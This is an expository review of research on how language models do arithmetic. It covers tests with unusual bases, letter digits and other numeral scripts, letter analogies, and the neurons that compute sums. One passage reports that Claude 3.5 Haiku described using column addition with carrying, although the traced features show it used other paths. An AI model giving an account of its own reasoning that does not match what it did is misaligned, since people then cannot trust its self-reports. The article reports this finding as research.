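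Numbers with the same number of digits differ in size from base to base, which complicates comparisons. The largest ten-digit number in base 7 equals 282,475,248 in base 10, which has only nine digits. Matching digit counts is fair to a model that calculates column by column, because both versions have the same number of columns. But if a model converts the base-7 numbers to base 10, calculates, and converts back, its base-10 calculation is shorter than in the matched base-10 problem, although the conversions add work.

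The other complication is a limit of 10,240 tokens per attempt. Base-7 multiplication used 7,391 tokens on average, compared with 2,702 for base-10 addition. In at least one condition the average equaled the limit, so nearly every attempt there must have reached it. Some attempts may therefore have failed only because the model ran out of tokens, especially if it used both routes to check its work.

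### A rare formula instead of a rare base

A new base changes several things at once, including the carries and sometimes the digit symbols. *Embers of Autoregression* avoids this by keeping the numbers in base 10 and changing the formula. The common task was to calculate

$$f(x) = \tfrac{9}{5}x + 32,$$

which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The rare task was to calculate $\tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$, which has no special use. Both take one multiplication by a fraction and one addition. GPT-4 got 33 percent of the common problems right and none of the rare ones.

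These problems used the same inputs for both formulas, so the answers differed, and the common formula's answers might have been more familiar. The researchers therefore ran another version with the same answers but different inputs. GPT-3.5 scored 60 percent on the common formula and 1 percent on the rare one, and GPT-4 scored 44 percent and zero. Answer frequency alone therefore cannot explain the gap.

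Recall could still explain why a model does better with the Fahrenheit conversion formula than with a rare one. Text written for international readers often gives a temperature on both scales, so a model may have seen 20 and 68 together many times. It might also have learned the conversion formula well without learning to use other constants in it. Testing temperatures that people rarely write about would help to distinguish these explanations. Wrong answers would help too. For an input of 20, the rare formula gives 59, but a model that slips into the Fahrenheit formula will answer 68, much as a model that slips into base 10 gives the decimal sum.

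The same study includes a closer parallel to number bases, decoding messages with shifted letters. A general procedure would handle every shift the same way, just as column addition works the same way in every base. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. The researchers counted how often each shift appeared in C4, a public collection of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. Wu and colleagues suspected that models did better in bases 8 and 16 because those bases were more familiar, but they had no such counts for number bases.

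The follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test of the two formulas with o1. The model scored about equally on both and used almost the same number of tokens for each, so the rare formula does not seem to have taken extra work.

Token counts can show that one task is harder than another even when accuracy on both is nearly perfect. When o1 formed acronyms, it scored 100 percent with the first letters of words and 99.9 percent with the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. A similar comparison of number bases would have to keep the operation the same, but the averages for base-7 multiplication and base-10 addition differ in operation as well as base.

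The equal results on the two formulas show that training in reasoning can remove a large gap between a common and a rare calculation, at least at this level of difficulty. On a harder version of the sorting task, o1 did better on the common variant, as it did in decoding, but the researchers did not test harder formulas.

### Stronger models

Yang, Yang and colleagues included stronger models in a test based on Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025). They divided each problem into stages, such as identifying the relevant quantities and recognizing what had changed, and gave the model the correct results of the earlier stages before testing the next. At the final stage, giving the outcome in the changed base, GPT-5 scored 82.7, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini 80.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4.

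These are F1 scores, which combine how much of the expected answer a model gave with how much of its answer was correct, so GPT-5's 82.7 does not mean it solved 82.7 percent of the problems. The different metric and the help with earlier stages make the results hard to compare with GPT-4's accuracy in 2023. All these models are at least a year old, so none of their scores measures how well the strongest models of late 2026 calculate in base 9.

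Even in base 10, most of the 2024 and 2025 frontier models that Bie and colleagues tested made errors on 20-digit sums when asked for just the answer. GPT-5, whose tokenizer puts up to three digits in each token, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer mistakes when it could run code.

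## Changing the digits instead of the base

Unlike a new number base, which changes the carry rule, new digit symbols change only the notation. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters *u*, *d*, *a*, *i*, *h*, *v*, *e*, *y*, *r* and *c*. In this notation, 27 + 65 becomes *ay* + *ev*. In the right-hand column, *y* + *v* is *da* (7 + 5 = 12), so one writes *a* and carries *d*. In the left-hand column, *a* + *e* is *r*, and adding the carried *d* gives *c*. The answer is *ca*, or 92.

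If $f$ replaces each digit of a number with its letter, addition in letters has to satisfy

$$f(A) \oplus f(B) = f(A + B).$$

A model can therefore decode the letters, add the numbers in its usual way and encode the result. Decimal-only rules are enough because columns still carry at ten, and instance recall is enough if the model has memorized 27 + 65 = 92. New symbols test whether a model can apply what it does with digits to other symbols. Unlike a new base, they cannot distinguish decimal-only rules from a general procedure.

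### Sums written in letters

Yan and colleagues built a set of 100,000 sums of whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. It includes every pair of numbers below 100, and each sum appears in both orders. Most models answered each question ten times. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Speed | 73.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8 | 4.3 |
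| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1 | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 56.0 |

The paper's abstract gives 7.5 percent as the highest score on letters, but six of the eleven models in its main table scored higher. Training in written reasoning helped. Llama 3.1 8B got 0.6 percent of the letter sums right, while a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on written reasoning got 11.0 percent.

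Accuracy depends strongly on the length of the numbers, which the average scores don't show. The paper gives accuracy by number of digits for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last column of the table below shows what a model would score on numbers from the middle of each range if it got 75 percent of digit columns right, with independent errors.

| Digits per number | Digits (%) | Letters (%) | Letters, predicted (%) |
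|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.1 | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| 4–6 | 79.0 | 24.3 | 23.7 |
| 7–9 | 73.6 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 10–12 | 72.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 13–16 | 68.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 18–20 | 60.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The prediction fits closely, so these scores look like those of a model that adds letters column by column and makes a mistake in one column in four. Such a model adds poorly but still applies a rule. In another of the paper's tables, however, the same model scores 29 percent on the shortest sums and 0.07 percent on sums of four to six digits. That drop is much too steep for a constant error rate, and the two tables cannot describe the same setup. Barman and colleagues also caution that longer numbers generally test both whether a model can represent the numeral and whether it can apply the procedure.

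With ordinary digits, some models' accuracy fell and then recovered as the numbers grew. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of memorized patterns, since a model using a real algorithm should only become less accurate. But Bie and colleagues found that tokenization makes GPT models misalign digits at some lengths, which can produce a similar curve even in a model with a sound rule.

The paper's strongest evidence that models do not use the same procedure across notations comes from further training. After training on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 83.0 to 97.2 percent on digits and fell from 0.6 percent to zero on letters. After training on letter sums, it reached 30.7 percent on letters and fell to zero on digits. The drop to zero on digits may exaggerate the separation, because a model trained to answer in letters might do so even when the question uses digits.

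### When the prompt gives each symbol's value

Yan and colleagues' prompt gives a table of 55 letter sums, instructions for adding by columns and two solved examples, but not the digit that each letter replaces. The table lists each pair in only one order, so to add a + e, the model has to find e + a and treat the two sums as equal.

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) made the task easier by stating the value of every symbol. They replaced the digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with words, put spaces between them, and asked for sums of three- to five-digit numbers. When the words were nonsense strings such as "rcxxy", GPT-4o got 94 percent right, DeepSeek's R1 96 percent, and o1 and DeepSeek-V3 100 percent. GPT-4o's score in letters was 9.6 percent. The two tests differ in length as well as in their prompts, and the nonsense-word test used only five sums,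 each repeated ten times. Still, GPT-4o can evidently add without seeing digits.

They then chose words that formed a sentence. In one case 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", where "France" meant plus and "word" meant equals. On questions like this, o1 scored 94 percent, DeepSeek-V3 88 percent, and GPT-4o and R1 both 40 percent. The paper prints identical scores for GPT-4o and R1 at every level but the first, which may be a copying error. The sums were the same five as before, so the models did not fail because they didn't know how to add them.

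### Does a + b equal b + a?

A model that understands addition should give the same answer to 27 + 65 and 65 + 27. Yan and colleagues counted the cases in which a model consistently got one order right and the other wrong over ten attempts. With ordinary digits, they found 1,771 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1,086 for Gemma 2 27B and 278 for Qwen2.5-14B. If the counts cover the whole set of about 50,000 pairs, Llama failed this way on roughly 3.5 percent of them.

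The counts were far lower with letters, at 81, 7 and zero. A violation requires one correct answer, and the models gave few of those, so the lower counts don't mean the models were more consistent.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns memorized for one order of the operands. For long numbers, those patterns cannot be whole sums, because there are far too many to memorize. But a model that adds column by column could still depend on order if it had learned 7 + 5 better than 5 + 7, or if it lined up the second number less reliably than the first. The test would measure instance recall better if it were limited to two-digit sums and combined with a frequency count. A model that has memorized its answers should usually do better on the order that is more common in its training text.

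### Stating the rules

Yan and colleagues also told models how to add ordinary numbers and showed them solved examples. They report that this made performance worse, but they have revised the size of the effect. The first version of the paper gave an average loss of 81.2 percent, while the latest gives 29.49 percent, and only for Qwen2.5-7B. The original figure may have come from the wrong comparison, because the paper also reports an average drop of 81.23 points when letters replace digits.

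The effect also varied between models. The researchers had another language model judge whether the carrying in each solution was correct. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 74.5 percent to between 38 and 55 percent, depending on the length of the numbers in the examples. Llama 3.2 11B's score rose slightly, from 17.4 to 19.7 percent, when those numbers had six or seven digits. When the models first explained addition in their own words, most scored about as well as they had without help.

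The layout of the examples offers a simpler explanation for the losses than a conflict between human rules and memorized patterns. The example for 1996 + 126 adds the columns and then rebuilds the answer as 2 × 1000 + 1 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1. A model that imitates this on a 20-digit sum has to write 20 extra terms, most with long strings of zeros, and add them up. In Wu and colleagues' study, by contrast, a single solved example with a compact layout made GPT-4 almost perfect in base 8.

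### Numerals from 20 other scripts

Many people write numbers with digits other than 0 to 9. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, 1729 is १७२९. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts. The problems covered all four operations and used numbers of one to eight digits. The models had to reply with only the answer, in the script of the question.

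Accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87 percent on average, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, although it had done best on letters when it could write out its steps. The other large models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

These models could usually read the numerals. When Reddy and colleagues asked them only to convert numbers to ordinary digits, Claude got 92 percent right on average, GPT-4o and Gemini 89 percent, and Llama 77 percent. All four were perfect in several scripts, including Devanagari and Bengali. They had trouble with very rare scripts such as Osmanya, which Somali speakers have used. Several models mistook it for Osage, a Native American script.

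To compare scripts, the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for the operation, the number of digits and the number of tokens per digit. They left out Gemini and five scripts on which scores were often zero. The last column below uses the regression coefficients to compare each script's odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) with the odds for ordinary digits. A value of 0.28 means the odds were 28 percent of those with ordinary digits.

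| Script | Share of digits in sampled training text (%) | Relative odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic | 12.2 | 0.28 |
| Devanagari | 9.1 | 0.14 |
| Bengali | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| Khmer | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Chinese | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Kannada | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Tamil | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Models did best with Perso-Arabic, the most common of these scripts, but frequency otherwise explains little. Kannada digits are about 45 times rarer than Devanagari digits, yet the penalty is almost the same. The Chinese result is a poor measure of new digits because the problems also used characters for ten, hundred and ten thousand, so the models had to handle a different way of building numbers. Across the scripts in the regression, each additional token per digit was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of a correct answer.

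Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference. Translating the operation or the whole question into a language that uses the script helped, and adding a list of digit values helped most. According to the regression, the prompt with the list multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.8, which offsets less than half of even the Perso-Arabic penalty on the log-odds scale.

The researchers also kept ordinary digits but punctuated them in six ways. Models did best with the American style, as in 922,436.38, and worst with the reverse, 922.436,38, which is common in Europe and Latin America. This is partly because the punctuation is ambiguous, since 4.359 is over four thousand in one convention and a little over four in the other. Most models did fairly well when the researchers accepted answers in any format. When the answer had to match the question's format, two solved examples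 largely fixed the problem, raising accuracy by 20 to 60 percent, so the cause was probably not an inability to add.

### Number puzzles in bases 4 to 19

In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) changed the symbols and the base together. Their template gives the values of three unfamiliar numerals and asks for a fourth. For example, if A B is 51, A C is 57 and D B is 41, then D C is 47. In base 9, the same symbols would stand for 46, 52 and 37, and the answer would be 43.

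They tested every base from 4 to 19 except 10, once with the letters A to D and once with random tokens. GPT-3.5 solved 14 of the 30 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 28, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of them. This looks much better than GPT-4's record at base-9 addition, but the template has a shortcut. Changing B to C adds the same amount whatever comes before it, so

$$DC = DB + (AC - AB).$$

For base 9, that is 37 + (52 − 46) = 43. The values are in ordinary decimal notation, so a model can solve the puzzle without working out the base or carrying in it. The result shows that an unfamiliar base does not confuse models when they can avoid calculating in it, but it is not evidence that they can add in an unfamiliar base.

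The same researchers also adapted ten linguistics competition puzzles about real languages with number systems such as base 6 or base 20. The models often failed because languages usually leave out the operations, as English leaves out "plus" in "twenty-three". When the researchers added the plus and multiplication signs but kept the base and the unfamiliar words, o1-mini solved nearly everything. The model had been unable to tell which operations to perform.

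### The scrambled alphabet

The dispute over how to interpret failures like these is most developed for a different task, letter-string analogies. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as students on such problems.

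Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in training. They gave it a scrambled alphabet that begins x y l k w b and asked for analogies in that order. They also used larger steps, so that a letter might change to the one two places later. GPT-3 got less than 10 percent right on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students still did well. GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet.

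Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the same contrast with 28 scrambled alphabets and with alphabets of invented symbols. On the simplest problems, people stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. Lewis and Mitchell also ran a comprehension check, an idea taken from Wu and colleagues, in which they asked the models for the letter before or after a given one. The models generally answered correctly, so they seemed to follow the new order in this check but not to use it in an analogy.

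Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the scrambled alphabet adds a side demand, a task the solver must complete that is not the ability being tested. Seeing that two letters are two places apart in a new alphabet requires counting positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. GPT-4 could name the distance between two letters only 10.8 percent of the time.

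The researchers then removed the side demand by testing a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used only to turn letters into positions. GPT-4 on its own got 21.7 percent of the analogies right, while the version with code did about as well as people. When told not to run code, this version scored 22.5 percent, so the gain came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. Written reasoning without code also helped, but less.

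Two points still support their opponents. The model can find the next letter in a printed list without counting, by copying the letter that follows, so counting explains failures on problems with wide steps better than failures on neighboring letters. Code also turns a strange alphabet into ordinary numbers, which may put the problem back into a form familiar from training. Webb and colleagues concede this but point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without instructions.

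Newer models have changed the disagreement, because a scrambled alphabet is no longer a general obstacle for language models, though it remains one for some. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet and 1,200 problems. GPT-5.4 got 99.2 percent right with neighboring letters and 97.3 percent with wider steps. GLM-5.3 got 58.7 and 29.5 percent. The earlier human average on the wider steps was 51.5 percent. The scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 became better at analogies or at finding letters in a list.

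### Side demands in arithmetic

To add numbers written in new symbols, a model has to read the mapping, convert both numbers to ordinary digits, add them and convert the answer back. Two eight-digit numbers with an eight-digit sum require 24 digit conversions. If a model got each conversion right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 24 right in only about 62 percent of problems, even if its addition were perfect.

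High scores on reading numerals don't rule out reading as the cause of failure on the arithmetic test. The models Reddy and colleagues tested could write down a converted number when that was the whole task, but in the arithmetic test they had to convert, calculate and convert back without writing any intermediate steps. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns that models asked for a direct answer may not show abilities that appear when they can reason in writing. A useful extra condition would let the models write the problem in ordinary digits first.

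Tokenization is another side demand. A tokenizer may join several letters of a string such as dcce into one token, which hides the individual symbols, or split one rare digit into several tokens. De Leeuw and colleagues avoided the first problem by putting spaces between symbols. Yan and colleagues did not add spaces, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

Yan and colleagues' letter sums also require the model to refer repeatedly to a table of 55 facts. A column with a carry takes two lookups, so a 20-digit sum can take nearly 40 lookups. To test whether memory was the problem, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write out an intermediate sum at each step. Its accuracy on the shortest sums fell from 55.4 to 29.3 percent, and they concluded that the model was failing to apply the rules. But writing out the extra sums also gave a weak model more chances to make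 mistakes.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared easier and harder tests of the same abilities, including analogies. The harder tests lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A 7-billion-parameter model's failure with letters is therefore weaker evidence about its ability to add than the same failure by a much larger model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that models use the same neurons for sums in symbols, words and code, which is some evidence from inside the models that notation can interfere with a method that otherwise works.

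If every failure could be blamed on a side demand, no test could count against a model. Webb and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the demand and measuring the effect. The same experiment is possible in arithmetic, but its results would mean different things for symbols and for bases. If code converted the letters to digits and back, the model would only have to do an ordinary base-10 sum, which most of these models already get right, so success would show nothing new about how they add. In base 9, a tester could supply every single-digit sum and still leave the model to carry at nine. If the model kept carrying at ten, neither the notation nor a missing digit sum could explain the mistake.

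## Neurons that respond to ranges and digit patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the arithmetic of four open models to individual neurons. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple property of the problem, such as an even first operand or a result between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of certain answers, and their combined effect usually favors the correct one. The researchers found nothing that resembled column addition, and they call the mechanism they did find a "bag of heuristics", which they place between a robust algorithm and memorization.

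The models were Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, and GPT-J, in which Razeghi and colleagues had found large frequency gaps. The problems looked like "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and no solved examples. The researchers kept only problems with a single-token answer, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one step. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
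|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

The division scores overstate the weaker models' ability, because the task ignores remainders and half of the answers are 0. GPT-J scored 23 percent on addition, far below the 88 percent that Razeghi and colleagues measured, but their problems used smaller numbers and came after solved examples.

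### Finding the parts that matter

To find the parts of a model that produce the answer, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. Into a run on 226 − 68 = 158, they copied the activity of one layer or attention head from a run on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17 = 38. If $r$ is the correct answer, $r'$ the answer to the other problem, and $P$ and $P^*$ the probabilities before and after the change, the effect is

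$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1.$$

Suppose the change cuts the probability of 158 from 90 to 30 percent and raises the probability of 38 from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The two ratios are 2 and 3, and the effect is 1.5.

Few attention heads had much effect. In Llama 3 8B, six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads served all four operations. One copies the first operand to the final position, which holds the equals sign, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second operand. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer at that position. A probe could read the answer accurately only there, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

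The researchers call the parts that do this work a circuit. When they replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages over many problems, the correct answer's score stayed at 96 percent of normal. They then narrowed the circuit by patching single neurons. For each operation, 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5 percent of the total, were enough to preserve most of the performance. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

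### What excites a neuron

Each neuron has an activation $a_n$, which depends on the problem, and an output vector $\mathbf{v}_n$, which training has fixed. The output of a layer is the sum

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = \sum_n a_n \mathbf{v}_n.$$

A neuron's activation determines how strongly it contributes, and its vector determines which answers it promotes. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of operands and checked which number tokens its vector promoted most.

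Many of the plots showed clear patterns. One neuron in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B responds to sums between about 240 and 270, and the ten numbers it favors most are 250 to 259. Another responds to differences divisible by 8 and favors numbers such as 192, 384 and 288. Some neurons respond to digit patterns, such as a 6 in the tens place of the result. One responds when the operands of a subtraction are equal and favors 0. Neurons that respond to only one operand often don't favor particular answers and seem to supply information to later layers.

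A program then compared the problems that activated each neuron most strongly with the problems that fit each candidate rule, and counted a match when the overlap exceeded 60 percent. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 percent matched at least one rule. That threshold allows many exceptions, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognize. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports neurons for the last digit, the tens digit and remainders of a sum in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

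### One sum as a vote

The way these neurons combine resembles a vote. Suppose a model adds 27 + 62 with only five rules, each of which gives one point to every answer that fits. This is how five candidate answers would score:

| Rule | 79 | 84 | 87 | 89 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 80 and 109 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit is 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
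| Odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 4 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

No single rule identifies 89, but it is the only number that fits all five. The rules also overlap. An odd number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 9, so 89 still scores highest without the last-digit rule, by 4 points to 3. Without the tens-digit rule as well, 89 and 99 tie. Real neurons differ in strength, and far more of them contribute, but the principle is the same.

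This overlap helps explain the results Nikankin and colleagues got when they silenced all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, on problems the rule covered, and generally fell less on problems it did not cover.

In another experiment, they identified the rules that applied to each problem and silenced neurons from all of those rules at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they silenced the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. This is the best evidence for their account, because they could predict which neurons mattered from the operands and the correct answer alone.

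One study compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so a lack of them did not cause the errors. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. For instance, a neuron for even first operands might respond to most even numbers but not to 226. The comparison covers only support for the correct answer, but the model can also make an error because a wrong answer gets too much support.

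### When the rules appear in training

Pythia's developers released copies of the model from many points in its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check when these neurons appeared. They examined Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The model gradually acquired the neurons found in its final version. At each earlier step, neurons that remained in the final version accounted for 79 percent of the rules' total contribution on average. Silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so the rules do not seem to have replaced another main mechanism during this period.

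The analysis cannot rule out a phase before training step 23,000 in which the model recalled individual memorized problems. Even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B answers only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions correctly. The researchers tested only problems that the model had answered correctly, so their result explains only its correct answers.

### Size and last digit in 36 + 59

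In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by studying how it adds 36 and 59. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They traced which features led to an answer and checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. They caution that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

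To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and estimates that the sum is near 92. The other takes the operands' last digits, 6 and 9, and looks up the last digit of the sum, 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Neither path needs an explicit carry, because the carry is implicit in the size estimate. The last digit leaves candidates that are ten apart, such as 85, 95 and 105, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum to identify the right one. In the column method, by contrast, one step produces both the digit to write and the carry.

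When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The same features were active as before, so it had not calculated the answer this way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give such explanations by imitating text, separately from learning to add. A model's description of column addition is therefore poor evidence that it uses column addition when it answers directly.

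The feature that looks up 6 + 9 is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict the minute at which a measurement ends. In a spreadsheet, it is active where a cost increases by a constant amount from row to row. Another example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can add 36 to 1959 to get the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

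The model has clearly memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5, much as people do. But it can apply this fact to sums of any size and in contexts without a written sum, which it couldn't do with a stored copy of 36 + 59 = 95. The fact is one of the "unit rules" that Hu and colleagues accept as part of following a rule.

The "bag" may also be more ordered than its name suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that Llama 3 8B has separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. A small examination of the neurons most specific to each digit found the same kinds of patterns that Nikankin and colleagues had described. On this view, the heuristic neurons are parts of digit-by-digit circuits. Neurons that respond to a last digit fit both accounts, but a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is harder to assign to one digit because it depends on both the hundreds and the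 tens.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues used only problems written in symbols. In July 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* extended their method to word problems and Python code, using three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers identified the important neurons for each format separately and compared the lists. The lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and less when the researchers included lower-ranked ones.

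They then kept only the shared neurons active in the later layers and replaced the activity of the rest with its average. Keeping a few hundred top-ranked neurons per layer preserved almost all performance on addition and subtraction. Silencing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance in all three formats, but silencing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The formats still differed in difficulty. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B got 97 percent right in code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in words. The researchers took problems that a model had solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. They concluded that a model fails in one format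 mainly because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a separate circuit.

The repairs show that all three formats use the same neurons to produce an answer, but not where the failure began. At the final position in these layers, the activity from a successful run already contains much of the answer, so copying it could correct a mistake that arose earlier, for instance when attention heads moved the operands. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat, since on average only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats.

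All three formats used ordinary base-10 digits, so the study doesn't show whether these neurons would also handle the letter sums of Yan and colleagues, or what they would do in base 9.

### Learning the easy digits first

*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied how such shortcuts might develop. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. Accuracy was above 95 percent for the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10 percent in the middle.

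Deng and colleagues explain this by asking how many input digits are needed to predict each digit of the answer. For 27 × 38, the last digit is 6, which depends only on 7 × 8 = 56. The leading digits of the operands largely determine the first digit of the answer, because they set its approximate size. A middle digit depends on several products and their carries. They conclude that models first learn shortcuts that use few digits and learn more complex ones later in training, and that the result is a series of mappings between symbols rather than an algorithm.

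Higher accuracy on the first and last digits than on the middle ones is weaker evidence against the use of an algorithm than has been suggested. In long multiplication of two five-digit numbers, the last column contains one product of digits and the middle column contains five. If a model gets each product right 70 percent of the time, it gets the last digit right 70 percent of the time, but gets all five products in the middle column right only 17 percent of the time. Small errors in the lower columns rarely change the first digit. A general but error-prone method would therefore also be most accurate on the first and last digits.

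In another experiment, which is more relevant to changes of rule, they trained the same models on altered operations such as $a + b + 15$ or $a \times b \times 4$. The models learned these about as well as ordinary addition and multiplication, with accuracy on new problems within 4 percentage points. If models can learn an unusual operation this easily from enough examples, their difficulty with base 9 may come more from having seen too few examples than from the base being inherently hard.

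### Predictions for unseen sums

A model that uses such rules should be able to add numbers it has never seen together. A last-digit rule for 7 and 2 covers 81 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so learning from some of them helps with the rest. Using these rules therefore differs from recalling individual sums, even if the model has memorized each rule.

The number of neurons is also evidence against recall. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, and Llama 3 8B adds 97 percent of them correctly, mostly using about 3,200 neurons. If each neuron stored one sum, these neurons would cover less than 4 percent of the pairs. A neuron could help store several sums, but the effects of ablation depend on properties that many sums share.

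Nikankin and colleagues did not test sums that they knew to be absent from the training text. The nearest test is by Hu and colleagues, in which GPT-2 solved every held-out sum when these were scattered at random but did much worse when they formed a solid block around 50 + 50. Rules for ranges of numbers could produce both results, since a model needs examples from a range to learn a reliable rule for it. No one appears to have checked whether GPT-2 had neurons that respond to ranges in that experiment.

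### Predictions for base 9

If a model applies a decimal last-digit rule in base 9, it gets the last digit wrong whenever the units digits add up to 9 or more. For 7 + 2, it writes 9 instead of 0, and for 8 + 5 it writes 3 instead of 4. This affects 36 of the 81 pairs of base-9 digits.

The size estimate works better in base 9 than the last-digit rule, which often points to a wrong answer. In base 9, a carry removes 9 from one column and adds 1 to the next. If the answer is read as an ordinary decimal number, a carry from the units column therefore adds 1 to the decimal sum, and a carry from the next column adds 10. For 27 + 62, this gives 89 + 1 + 10 = 100. The estimate is thus never off by more than 11 for two-digit numbers. In the five-rule example above, the correct answer of 100 would get one point and 89 would still get five.

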